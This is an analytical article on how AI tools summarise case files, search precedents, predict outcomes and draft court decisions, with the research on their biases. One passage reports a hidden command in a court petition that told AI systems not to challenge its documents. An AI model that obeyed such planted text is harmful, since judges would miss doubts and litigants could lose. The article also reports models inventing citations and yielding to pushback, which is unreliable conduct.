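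The time saved on each filing is small, but it adds up. A Texas clerk takes 2.15 minutes on average to review an envelope, a set of documents filed together. At 9.4 million envelopes a year, this comes to about 337,000 hours, or the 161 full-time jobs in Tyler's estimate. Accepting filings faster doesn't necessarily speed up cases, though. NCSC reports that when the Texas software ran all weekend, staff arrived on Monday to two and a half days' worth of approved filings and felt they were always behind. The court now runs it only during business hours.

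Registries also do work that looks clerical but requires legal judgment. The Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists the review of applications for indigency among the office's uses of AI. These applications come from people who say they are too poor to pay the costs of a case. Checking that a form is complete is clerical, but deciding whether an applicant is poor enough means applying a legal standard to their circumstances, and an error could keep them out of court.

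An ordinary program can calculate a deadline without AI, and errors come from the data it is given. Suppose the bank has 15 working days to reply, counted from the day after it receives notice on Monday, 2 March 2026. The last day is Monday, 23 March, or 24 March if the 19th is a local holiday. A program without that holiday in its calendar will mark a reply filed on the 24th as late, and the court might then treat the customer's account as undisputed. The bank's lawyers would probably notice and object. But a person without a lawyer who relies on a date that is a day too late may lose the chance to appeal unless they persuade the court to excuse the mistake.

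Calculating a deadline involves AI when a model has to work out from the text of an order which event starts the period and how long the party has. Routine orders also involve AI, because they depend on which documents the software has identified in the file. If the customer's bank statements are mislabelled, the software may ask her to file them again. This is a nuisance for a lawyer, but a person without one who believes she has already complied may ignore the request and have her case dismissed.

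### Transcripts and anonymised judgments

Speech recognition software transcribes recordings of hearings. Developers usually measure its quality by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An hour of testimony might contain 9,000 words, so a rate of 2% means 180 errors. Most will be harmless, but the rate counts every error equally. If a customer says "I did not agree to the insurance" and the transcript drops the "not", the error reverses her evidence but adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the rate.

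Transcript errors are also harder to spot when the text makes sense. A proofreader will notice garbled words but may miss an error that reads normally, such as "I did agree to the insurance." Someone who was in the room may remember what the witness said, but a judge on appeal did not hear the testimony.

Israel is replacing court typists with automatic transcription software. By February 2026, 450 courtrooms, about half of the total, had equipment for automatic recording and transcription, according to *האולם הדיגיטלי יוצא לדרך* ("The digital courtroom gets under way"), a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. An official of the courts administration had told Globes in August 2025 that the software was "sometimes" more accurate than typists and could pick up unusual names that people mishear. This may be right, but "sometimes" leaves open how often the software is less accurate.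 The software also makes the audio searchable. This is an advantage over a typed record with no recording, because a lawyer who doubts a sentence can listen to it, though errors that no one suspects may still go unnoticed.

Anonymisation software finds names, addresses and identity numbers in a judgment and removes them. Israel's courts administration planned to use its AI tool for family judgments, which courts may publish only after deleting identifying details. The tool would mark each proposed deletion as a tracked change, and the judge would only have to approve them. Tracked changes make unnecessary deletions easy to reject, but they direct the judge to the details the software found and leave unmarked any it missed, such as the name of a child's school.

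The Spanish Ministry of Justice's tool has a similar limit. According to CEPEJ, it replaces the names and places it detects with hyphens and lets the user jump to each one. The hyphens can make a judgment hard to follow, since a reader can't tell whether two of them stand for the same person. Even without names, a judgment can identify people through descriptions such as "the only paediatrician in the town", which a reader from a small town will recognise.

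Switzerland's Chat-TF system removes names from a query before sending it to an outside chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example to request a summary, and then puts the names back into the answer. If Chat-TF misses a name, the court has disclosed it to an outside company and can't undo the disclosure by correcting the error later.

### How a language model summarises a file

The bank's 200 pages might contain 80,000 words. The simplest way to summarise them is to give a language model the whole text and instruct it to write a summary. Many current models can take that much text at once. The model writes the summary word by word, without first listing all the facts and striking out the unimportant ones, so it leaves no record of what it left out.

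The model receives the instruction and the file as text in the same input, so a sentence in the file can work as an instruction. Veja reported that the hidden command in the Parauapebas petition also told AI systems not to challenge the documents. A summary tool that followed such a command could leave out doubts about a document that a judge needs to know about.

For longer files, a tool can summarise each document and then summarise the summaries, but the losses add up. If each round keeps 90% of the important facts, only 81% remain after two, and the model that writes the final text can't recover a fact that the earlier round dropped.

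Chat tools often search the file before they write. Suppose the judge asks whether the customer agreed to the policy. The software has already split the file into 200 passages of, say, 400 words each. For each passage, a model has computed an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meaning. The software also computes an embedding for the question and ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to it.

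The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by both lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (2, 1) and a clause in the contract about consent is (4, 3), the sum is 11, the lengths are about 2.24 and 5, and the similarity is 0.98. If the customer's remark on the sales call is (1, 3), its similarity to the question is only 0.71.

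The software then gives the language model the question and the highest-ranked passages, perhaps ten, which total 4,000 words, or 5% of the file. The model writes its answer from these passages. The contract clause will probably be among them because it uses the words "agree" and "policy". On the call, the customer may have said only "I came for the loan, I don't want anything extra", which contains neither word. If 30 passages rank above this statement, the model never receives it and cannot mention it, however capable the model is.

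Splitting the text into passages can also cause errors. If the salesperson's question "Shall I add the insurance?" ends one passage and the customer's "No" begins the next, neither passage shows that she refused. Overlapping the passages or giving the model more of them reduces this problem, but the more text the model receives, the more it has to leave out when it writes.

### Finding precedents

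Software can search for precedents by ranking stored court decisions, or passages from them, by their similarity to the question. A model may then describe the best matches. The court can link each result to a real decision in the collection, which makes invented citations less likely than when a model writes without retrieving any texts.

Similarity is a poor guide to legal authority. A decision remains just as similar to a new case after a higher court overrules it. "A copy of the signature proves consent" and "a copy of the signature does not prove consent" share almost all of their words, so a search can return either for the same question. To present the law correctly, the software also needs a record of which court decided, when, and whether the decision still stands. Barak Leizer, legal adviser to the Israeli judiciary, told Globes in August 2025 that AI in Hebrew could not distinguish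 a law from a bill. Newer models may do better, but the collection should record the status of each text so that the search tool doesn't rely on the model to infer it.

Some courts have people choose in advance which texts an AI tool uses. Ukraine's Supreme Court has a database of its own legal positions, which includes elements of generative AI. In Bulgaria, according to CEPEJ, judges in various fields selected the anonymised decisions used to train an AI model, and appellate and cassation judges select some of the case law it uses in drafts. This selection keeps out irrelevant and unreliable material, but a line of cases nobody selected will not appear, however well the judge words the question.

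As with sorting, missed items are hard to find. Suppose 12 decisions in the collection bear on the customer's case, and the search returns ten results, eight of them relevant. The judge can spot the two irrelevant ones by reading them, but doesn't know about the four that are missing. If those four are the decisions in which customers won, the judge gets a one-sided view of the law, even though the list looks quite good.

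The parties' lawyers offer some protection against missed precedents, since each has a reason to cite the decisions that help their client. This protection is weaker if one side has no lawyer, or if both lawyers use the same search tool as the judge. A judge can also run the search twice, once in the words of each side. For a question about signatures, the second search takes a minute and may bring up decisions that the first ranked too low.

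### Why omissions are hard to notice

A judge can find a false statement in a summary faster than an omission. Suppose a summary of 200 pages of a bank's documents contains 20 statements, each with a page reference. If one gives 4 May as the date the customer signed and refers to page 43, the judge can open page 43 and check. At a minute per statement, checking all 20 takes 20 minutes. To make sure that the summary leaves out nothing important, the judge has to read all 200 pages, which takes six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes per page.

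Checking a summary can even make things worse. If it mentions the signed contract but not the customer's objection on the sales call, a judge who checks each statement against the file will find them all accurate and trust the summary more.

The parties' pleadings are a better check on a summary than page references, because each side has picked out the facts it considers important. A judge who reads the petition first knows that the customer denies consent and will notice if the summary omits this. Reading the pleadings takes little effort and doesn't depend on the software. The check fails when the decisive point is in the attachments and the party did not recognise its importance, which is more likely for people without lawyers.

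To measure omissions, a court would have to have experienced readers list the important facts in some files before they see any summary. Suppose they agree on 20 facts, and the summary correctly reports 17 of them and states nothing false. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 85%. An evaluation that only checks whether the summary's statements are true would give it full marks. The readers will disagree about some facts, so the court should also measure how often two of them choose the same ones. If they agree on only 85% of the facts, a tool that reports 85% of them may be about as good as a person.

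Courts have little evidence about how AI tools affect their work. By June 2026, CEPEJ had listed 176 digital tools for justice systems, mostly in Europe. Of the 51 it added in 2025, 33 were for decision support, a category that includes software for summarising texts, and nine were for searching documents (some tools belong to two categories). But it found that countries had no systematic way to collect and analyse data on the effects of these tools. CEPEJ wrote that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that there is so far no evidence that it makes decisions more accurate.

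### Israel's court chat

The Israeli judiciary's tool, whose name translates roughly as "law chat", illustrates what courts want from case summaries and how little they know about the quality of those summaries. The courts administration built it on Google's Gemini models and connected it to the judiciary's case management system. It works only with the documents of the case at hand and has no access to the internet or to databases of legislation and case law. Before it can analyse earlier sentences, someone has to transfer the rulings from a separate search tool run by the legal publisher Nevo.

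Before the first hearing, the chat summarises each side's arguments and lists where they agree and disagree. Later, the judge can ask it to collect the main arguments from the closing submissions or to compare what the witnesses said about an event. Some judges have it put all the expert opinions in a table.

Globes reported in August 2025 that an assistant takes 45 minutes to prepare an average case for its first hearing, while the chat takes a minute and a half. The chat's figure, like that for Peru's Amauta Pro, leaves out the time a person needs to check the text, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving. If checking took 20 minutes, the chat would still save 23.5 minutes, about half the assistant's time. Shiri Lang, the judiciary's deputy director for innovation, said the total saving remained much larger than the time spent checking, but she gave no figures.

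The 45 minutes may also be an ideal rather than the usual time. According to the same report, assistants sometimes handle 15 cases in a day, which would take more than 11 hours at 45 minutes each. On those days, they must already be working less thoroughly or starting with simpler files. The chat should then be compared with a hurried assistant, and it might well do better.

Lang estimated that 80% of the tool's outputs were accurate and called this a very good starting point. The figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as an output and whether an omission counts as an error. If an output is a whole case summary and errors occur independently, an assistant who prepares 15 cases can expect three faulty summaries, and the chance that all 15 are accurate is below 4%. If an output is the answer to a single question and many of the errors are trivial, the tool is much better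 than that.

Dana Amir, a district court judge in Tel Aviv who took part in the pilot, had a better impression. She had hardly come across substantial errors and had found no inventions, which she attributed to the closed system. But the tool sometimes skipped a point, and she then told it to say more about, for instance, a meeting on a certain day. She could catch these omissions because she reads the pleadings herself. Restricting the tool to the case file removes many opportunities to invent law, but it doesn't prevent the tool from leaving facts out of a summary.

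The rollout has taken longer than planned. The pilot began in early 2025 in the chambers of 15 judges, with another 60 to follow that summer. The administration hoped to reach all 900 judges and registrars in the first quarter of 2026, but in February 220 judges were using the tool. In March, the administration sent all judges, registrars and staff an ethics code for AI, according to Srugim's *השלכות ה-AI*. By May, the pilot covered 1,000 judges and assistants, and the administration expected 1,650 to start using the tool within a month, according to Globes' *השופטים יקבלו כלי חדש שיסייע לעבודתם. הוא יפחית את העומס?* ("Judges will get a new tool to help with their work. Will it reduce the load?").

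The tool had also recently gained a feature that lets judges open the source of an answer, which makes false statements much easier to catch. A planned update will show the state of a case within seconds and raise a red flag if documents are missing. The flag could help with one kind of omission, since software can look for a missing expert opinion. But judges may also come to assume that a file without a flag is complete.

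### Who decides what the judge sees

Barboza and Buss ask who decides what the judge sees. This matters because a judge can weigh only the facts and precedents she knows about. If she relies on a summary, whoever or whatever produced it has limited the decisions she can reach. If she never learns that the customer refused the insurance, she can reason carefully, apply the right precedent and still decide the case wrongly.

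Many proposals for using AI in courts assume that preparing a case is separate from deciding it. In *The prepared judge* (2026), published by the legal software company Thomson Reuters, Butler argues that AI excels at streamlining preparation, not decision-making, and she counts summarising briefs as preparation. In *O juiz de carne e osso*, Luengo and Santos distinguish between analysing the evidence, forming the judge's conviction and writing the decision, and regard forming the conviction as the most sensitive. The distinction is useful for deciding where a judge must not delegate. But the judge forms her conviction from the evidence as she knows it, so an omission in the analysis carries over into her conviction even if no machine took part in forming it.

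*Juiz 'ex machina'*, an opinion piece in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, welcomes systems that locate relevant passages and build chronologies, but insists that machines must not weigh evidence. These positions can conflict, because a system that locates relevant passages has to treat the others as irrelevant. In most files this is harmless, because nobody would dispute that a bank's address or its general terms on credit cards have no bearing on the case. But when relevance is itself the issue, as with an ambiguous remark on a sales call, the system has made a small judgment about the evidence.

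The worry is much weaker if the judge chooses the questions and reads the documents that matter, as Amir does when using the chat. It is stronger when the tool also supplies the questions. The Superior Court of Los Angeles is testing a system called Learned Hand that summarises filings, organises evidence and drafts decisions. Its founder said in Sud.ua's *Суд в США тестирует ИИ для подготовки судебных решений по гражданским делам* that judges click on options and don't have to write queries. This makes the system easier to use, and a good standard list of questions may be more thorough than a tired judge's. But the supplier, or whoever sets up the options, then influences what the judge asks about every case. The founder also said that the main cost lies in checking text rather than generating it, which is a reason to be wary of any estimate of time saved that counts only the generating.

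### The comparison with clerks

Judges have never read everything. Clerks and assistants have always summarised files and picked out precedents, and judges have signed decisions based on their work. Clerks get tired, skip attachments and have opinions about who should win, so it would be unfair to compare a tool with a clerk who makes no mistakes. Nobody routinely measures how many facts clerks' summaries omit.

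This reply is right that if a judge may rely on an assistant's selection, selection by software is not objectionable in itself. A tool may even do better on long files, because it doesn't tire and a judge can have it go through the same file again after the assistant has gone home. Ami Kobo, another Israeli district judge, cited this availability in Globes as one of the tool's benefits, comparing it to an intern who is always there. He added that he has to check it because it makes mistakes.

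The comparison between AI and a human assistant is weaker on trust. Israeli judges have told Leizer that they don't check everything a long-serving assistant writes either. He concedes that they have a point, but replies that a judge knows such an assistant's strengths and weaknesses and still has to supervise. A reasonable user can't say what an AI tool checks or how it cross-checks. After five years together, a judge may know that an assistant is careful with dates but careless with expert reports. She can also learn how a tool tends to perform, but the supplier may replace the model next month, and what she has learned may no longer apply.

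The tool also changes the assistant's job. Israel's courts administration says that assistants will verify the chat's output before the judge does, so two people will check it. This could work well for false statements. If each person catches 80% of them and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. The second check may add almost nothing for omissions, because both people start from the same summary and open the same sources. An assistant who spent 45 minutes preparing the file produced a summary and could also answer the judge's questions about the documents, having been through them. If the assistant now spends ten minutes checking references, nobody in the judge's chambers may have read the file.

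A clerk's blind spots affect only the judges that clerk works for. If a clerk tends to overlook what customers say on sales calls, this harms only customers in that courtroom, and an appeal brings the case before people with different habits. A tool used throughout a country can overlook the same kind of remark in every courtroom. If the appeal court uses the same tool to summarise the file, its summary may have the same gap, and the appeal will then be much less of a fresh review than the customer has reason to expect.

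## How systems suggest an outcome or draft a decision

A judge given a summary or a list of precedents must still work out what the court should do. Some systems also suggest an answer, in one of four forms: a risk score, a predicted outcome, an alert that a draft departs from similar cases, or a draft decision. Developers build each form from different material, and the suggestion cannot account for anything missing from that material.

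| Form | Built from | What comes out | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Records of past defendants and what they did later | A number, or a band such as "high" | What this person will do |
| Predicted outcome | Past judgments | A likely result, or a sentence in months | Whether those judgments were right |
| Deviation alert | Past judgments that resemble the draft | A warning | Whether the judge had a good reason to depart from them |
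| Draft from a template | Texts that the court has already written | A standard text with the blanks filled in | Whether a fact without a blank matters |
| Draft from a language model | Very large amounts of text, plus the instruction and the file | New text | Whether a sentence is true or only likely |

### Risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do a particular thing, such as miss a hearing or commit another offence. Criminal courts, especially in the United States, use these scores when deciding on bail, sentences or parole. The best-known system is COMPAS, a commercial product that has drawn much academic criticism for reinforcing social biases (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026, *Gender Bias in LLMs*).

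To build a simple score, developers take the records of thousands of past defendants, note who later missed a hearing, and use a statistical program to find the weights that best fit those results. Suppose the score starts at −1 for every defendant, adds 0.3 for each earlier conviction and 0.8 for a previously missed hearing, and subtracts 0.04 for each year of age over 20. A 25-year-old with two convictions and a missed hearing gets −1 + 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2. The formula 1/(1 + e^−0.2) turns this into a 55% probability of missing a hearing. If the court treats everything above 50% as high risk, he is rated high risk. But if a clerk entered the earlier missed hearing by mistake, the sum should have been −0.6 and the probability 35%.

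The 55% means that about 55 of every 100 past defendants with the same entries missed a hearing. It doesn't show whether this man is more like them or like the other 45. His sister may have promised to drive him to court, but that can't affect the score if the form has no field for it.

The results the program learns from also have gaps. A tool that predicts new arrests will rate someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood as riskier than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. And if judges have detained nearly everyone with a certain record, the data can't show what those people would have done if released.

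How much risk justifies keeping a person in custody is a legal question that even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle. Some rules ban certain scores however accurate they are.

### Outcomes predicted from past judgments

To build a prediction system, developers collect past court cases, separate the facts from the result, and train a model to predict the result from the facts. If a customer says she never bought the bank's insurance, the output might be "claim allowed, 78%". A general language model can also predict the result without special training if someone gives it the facts and asks.

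According to Harašta and colleagues, even GPT-2, an early language model, did better than chance at simulating US Supreme Court rulings, and later models have improved significantly. But a systematic review they cite found persistent weak performance, small and unbalanced datasets, and labelling problems. Recent models can still make mistakes when the evidence conflicts, and the order in which they receive the evidence may affect the result.

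Tests can make prediction look easier than it is, because they often take the facts from the published judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. Suppose a customer claims that her signature was forged. If the judge agreed, the judgment states that the customer did not sign, and almost any program could then predict who won. When the court needs a suggestion, it has a petition that alleges forgery and a reply that denies it.

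Published judgments also cover only some disputes. If banks settle the claims they expect to lose, those claims never reach judgment, and a model trained on the rest will make new claims look weaker than they are.

### Why agreement with past judgments is not correctness

Developers usually measure a prediction system by how often it agrees with past judgments. Suppose a court has 1,000 judgments on bank insurance, and 100 of them are wrong because the judges accepted a photocopied signature as proof of consent. A system that reproduces all 1,000 results, including the errors, scores 100%. A system that gets the law right every time disagrees with the 100 wrong judgments and scores 90%, so this measure ranks it below the system that repeats the errors.

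Czech custody cases show how a program could often agree with the courts without considering the circumstances of any child. Czech law on the care of children after divorce doesn't distinguish between mothers and fathers, but Harašta and colleagues report that mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. A program that always predicted "mother" would have matched most decisions in both years. The older judgments weren't necessarily wrong, since what parents ask for may also have changed. But a system trained on them would have kept suggesting sole custody for mothers even as judges ordered it less often.

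Accuracy and fairness can conflict. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had language models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and compared the results with the real sentences. The models that came closer to the real sentences were also more biased. Earlier research had found that Chinese courts punish people with rural household registration more heavily, and when a defendant's registration affected a model's sentence, the model also tended to be harsher on outsiders. The correlation between accuracy and bias is what one would expect if the models had learned the bias from court judgments, but it covers a small number of models and doesn't prove that they did.

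Past judgments are good evidence of the law, and in routine cases most of them are probably right. A lawyer advising a client needs a prediction of how the judge will rule, but a judge deciding how she should rule has to consider more than how judges usually rule.

To test whether a system's suggestions are correct, a court could have several experienced judges decide the same files from the original papers, without seeing the old judgment or the system's suggestion. If the judges agree with each other but not with the old judgment, that judgment is a poor standard for measuring the system. If the judges disagree among themselves, a single accuracy figure will mean little for that kind of case.

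### Alerts that a draft departs from similar cases

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's draft with earlier judgments. The software extracts features of the case, such as the charge, the amount stolen and whether the defendant confessed. It then finds past cases with similar features and works out the usual range of results. If the draft falls too far outside this range, the software sends a warning to the judge and, in some courts, to a supervisor.

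Suppose the software finds 200 similar thefts, and the middle 90% of the sentences run from 18 to 30 months. If the judge drafts a sentence of 12 months, the software issues an alert. It issues the same alert whether the judge overlooked an earlier conviction or was lenient because the defendant stole medicine for his child, a detail the software does not extract.

Alerts flag decisions that differ from the usual one, so they are a poor sign of error when the usual decision is wrong. If most judges wrongly accept photocopied signatures as proof, only a judge who correctly rejects them will get an alert, and will get one each time.

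Alerts can also make sentences more uniform without anyone intending it. If the software flags every draft sentence outside the middle 90% of recent sentences, about one draft in ten will trigger an alert, however consistent the judges become. If judges respond by moving towards the middle, the range shrinks, and a sentence that was ordinary this year can trigger an alert next year.

Alerts about unusual decisions have an advantage over other suggestions, because the judge has already reached a view before she sees one. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, suggests that AI could flag decisions that depart from the usual pattern in ways that point to bias, so that judges think again before they finalise a sentence. This seems sensible if the alert goes only to the judge and shows the cases behind it, since she can then check whether they resemble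 hers. If it also goes to her superior, she has a reason to change a sentence she believes is right.

### Drafts built from templates

Template systems assemble drafts from text that people have already written. One example is Prometea, which the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires developed to prepare its own legal opinions and which Colombia's Constitutional Court later tried out for selecting cases. In Buenos Aires, a staff member enters the case number, and the program finds the earlier decisions in the case, matches them with patterns from past cases and proposes the standard opinion that fits. It then asks for missing details and fills them in. The opinion goes to the city's highest court, where the judges receive it as a recommendation from the prosecutor's office.

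SIGMA does similar work in Brazil's third federal region, which covers the states of São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul. It compares the documents in a new case with texts the judge's office has used before, then ranks templates by how likely they are to fit. Someone in the office picks one and adapts it. The judge keeps her own wording, and the office can choose a lower-ranked template if the top one is wrong.

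The accuracy of such a system usually means how often it picks the template that the staff would have picked. This again measures agreement with past practice, but that is more reasonable here because the staff chose the templates for this purpose.

Templates limit what can go wrong. A person wrote every sentence and could check its citations once for all future cases, so the program cannot invent a precedent. The same input also normally produces the same draft. But a template has blanks only for the facts its author expected. One for rejecting claims about bank insurance may have blanks for the customer's name, the contract date and the amount charged, and none for an allegation that someone forged the signature. If a customer makes that allegation, the draft can be correct in every blank and still address a different dispute from the customer's.

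Mistakes in a template also spread to the decisions made from it. If an office uses an outdated template 500 times before anyone notices, 500 people get the same wrong decision. The court can at least find all of these decisions afterwards by searching for the template's text.

### How a language model comes to invent a citation

A language model writes a draft one word at a time, computing how probable each possible next word is given the instruction, the case file and the draft so far. It learned these probabilities from text in which judges usually support a statement of law with a citation. The model is therefore very likely to produce a citation after a phrase like "as this court has consistently held", whether or not a suitable case exists.

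Citations follow a strict pattern of court, type of appeal, number, judge and date. Training data contains this pattern many thousands of times but may contain a particular case number only once or twice, so a model learns the pattern much more reliably than the number. If a case number has seven digits and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all seven right is 0.9 to the power of seven, or 48%. Even when no real decision fits, the model can produce a number of the right length, a judge who sits on that court and a plausible date, so a wrong citation looks just like a correct one.

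This process does not include looking up the decision. Courts can add that step by having software search a collection of real decisions first and automatically check that every cited number exists. This should catch most invented decisions. But a draft can also cite a real decision for something it does not hold, so someone still has to read the cited decisions.

Models produce confident but unsupported reasoning in much the same way. Published judgments sound certain even when the judge hesitated, so a model that imitates them sounds certain too. Developers also train models to give helpful answers, and a complete draft seems more helpful than a note that the file doesn't show whether the customer agreed. If evidence of consent is missing, the model may insert the sentence that usually appears at that point in a judgment, such as one stating that the documents prove the customer accepted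 the policy.

The reasons in a draft also may not be what led to the result. If the judge gives the model the outcome, as Madeira Dezem does in São Paulo, the model writes reasons for that outcome and could have written equally fluent ones for the opposite. If the model picks the outcome, its reasons may not match it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide appeals and name the winner in the last line. They noticed that the name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it.

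Errors from AI-assisted drafting have already reached real orders, as two American judges have acknowledged, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

### Tests with irrelevant details

Several researchers have given language models judicial tasks to find out what affects their answers. They usually change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes.

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 kinds of detail that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's religion, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They told a model to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, then changed one detail and asked again. For each detail, they left out offences where it can matter legally, such as bribery when the detail was the defendant's occupation. They produced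 177,100 versions of the facts.

Changing one detail changed the result in over 15% of cases on average (around 18% elsewhere in the paper), even with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. This figure seems to include every difference, even one of a month, and part of it may be noise, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Many of the changes had a consistent direction, which is more worrying. The researchers made 96 comparisons per model, of which about ten would look significant by luck alone at the more lenient of their two thresholds. For 14 of 15 models, the number of significant results was too high to be due to luck.

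When the defendant's gender affected the sentence, women generally received the lighter one. Court level was among the details with the strongest bias. Hu and colleagues had suspected this might happen, because higher courts handle more serious cases and a model could learn to associate them with heavier punishment. That association exists in the data, but it doesn't justify a heavier sentence for the same theft in a higher court.

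The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so the models' sentences must often have been much too long.

The test probably made the models look somewhat worse than they would in careful use. The instructions forbade any explanation, which kept most of them from working through the case before answering. The irrelevant detail, such as the defendant having no savings, also had its own sentence, and a reader may reasonably assume that a stated fact is relevant. But real case files are full of such facts, and judges are supposed to ignore them.

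Harašta and colleagues studied the effect of gender in a single invented divorce under Czech law. One parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent, and four models proposed how to divide the children's time between the two. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and obtained 2,494 usable answers. They designed the test to show what ordinary people might learn from a chatbot, but a judge could ask the same question.

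Averaged over nine problems, every model gave Eve more time than Adam when she had the problem. The difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 (41% compared with 38%) and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 (49% compared with 31%).

Such gaps are easy to misread. When one parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided for Adam 29% of the time and for Eve 70%. When Parent1 and Parent2 replaced the names, the split was still 34% to 65%, so the names explain only a small part of the difference. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, which may have affected the decisions directly or by hinting at the parent's gender.

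When one parent has been violent towards the other, the names do seem to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a violent Adam 27% of the children's time and a violent Eve 68%, while the nameless parents got 29% and 30%. It would be strange for a model to leave the children with a violent mother more than two thirds of the time, so some answers may have recorded the other parent's share by mistake. A share of 32% for Eve would fit the other figures quite well. The researchers generally didn't keep the full answers, so this would be hard to check. They ran no significance tests and describe their results as preliminary.

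Liu's test is smaller still, with five models and ten answers to each question. It covers two human tendencies: thinking better of people because they are victims, and letting prestige influence a judgment. When a classmate broke a student's iPad, the models rated the student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale than when nothing happened. In an earlier study, people raised their rating by 0.5 points. Prestige mostly affected the models less than it affects people. In a discrimination case, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, while the human benchmark was three times.

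Some of these results are hard to interpret. In a more serious story about a sexual assault, one ChatGPT model gave the woman nine points out of nine even in the version without the assault, so adding the assault could not raise her rating. The human figures also come from other studies with somewhat different stories. The most useful result for a court may be how much the answers varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million in the discrimination case, a much wider spread than the threefold difference between its averages for the two companies. A judge who asks once sees a single figure and cannot tell where in that range it lies.

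### Tests with arguments, precedent and sympathy

A good judge is open to persuasion but doesn't simply side with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis tested how models handle this, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of different ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Then 20 judge set-ups, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons, decided who should win. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the case counted. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of the trials, depending on the judge set-up.

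Better arguments should win more often, so this isn't necessarily a fault, and in cases this hard nobody can say which result was right. But it is doubtful that the models and human lawyers assess arguments the same way. GPT-4o's arguments were consistently the least persuasive to the judge models, but neither of the two law graduates who compared arguments in pairs ranked them last. The graduates' rankings are weak evidence, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. No human judges decided the cases from these arguments, so the study can't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

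The effect of presentation order is harder to defend. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of the trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent. GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting was the least consistent, doing no better than chance. It had seemed the hardest to sway in the main test, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. A court that wants to use a model's suggestion could run each case in both orders and ignore the suggestion if the winner changes. This check adds little expense, but it would not catch an answer that is wrong in both orders.

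Arguing with the tool is a less reliable check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, first decided cases without arguments. When the researchers started over and included an argument for the losing side, it changed its decision in 11% of trials. When they gave the same kind of argument as a reply to the decision it had just made, it changed its decision in 55%. GPT-5.1 was a little less likely to change its decision when its earlier answer was included. So if a judge objects to a suggestion and the model changes it, this doesn't show that her objection was sound.

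In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, the reverse of the result with the judges.

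This can count in the model's favour, because the law should apply equally to people the judge likes and people she doesn't. But sympathy can also alert a judge to a case that the rule's drafters did not foresee. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judgment and not try to replicate all of it. In a later lecture, covered in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described the models as formalist and the judges as less consistent. However, everyone in the experiment was given the facts, so it leaves out the question on which the bank customer's case depends, whether she agreed to the policy.

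### Which models the tests cover

| Test | Models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, including DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B | The real sentences |
| Suttle and Lillis | 20 set-ups, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in later tests) | Two law graduates, who only rated arguments |
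| Liu | ChatGPT 5 Instant and Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Figures from earlier studies |
| Harašta and colleagues | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 | None |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o | 31 federal judges |

None of these five tests covers the more capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released, which may well do better. Many of the models in the table were small or cheap versions even when they were new. In Suttle and Lillis' test, the large commercial models were much less sensitive to the order of the arguments than most of the small ones. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models were no less biased than smaller ones. They also found no link between release date and bias, although their models span only about a year.

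How models perform in general matters less to a court than how the one in its own tool performs on its kind of case and in its language. A court can repeat the method on 100 closed files by changing the customer's name or the order of the pleadings and counting how many suggestions change. It would have to run the test again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

### Consistency between judges

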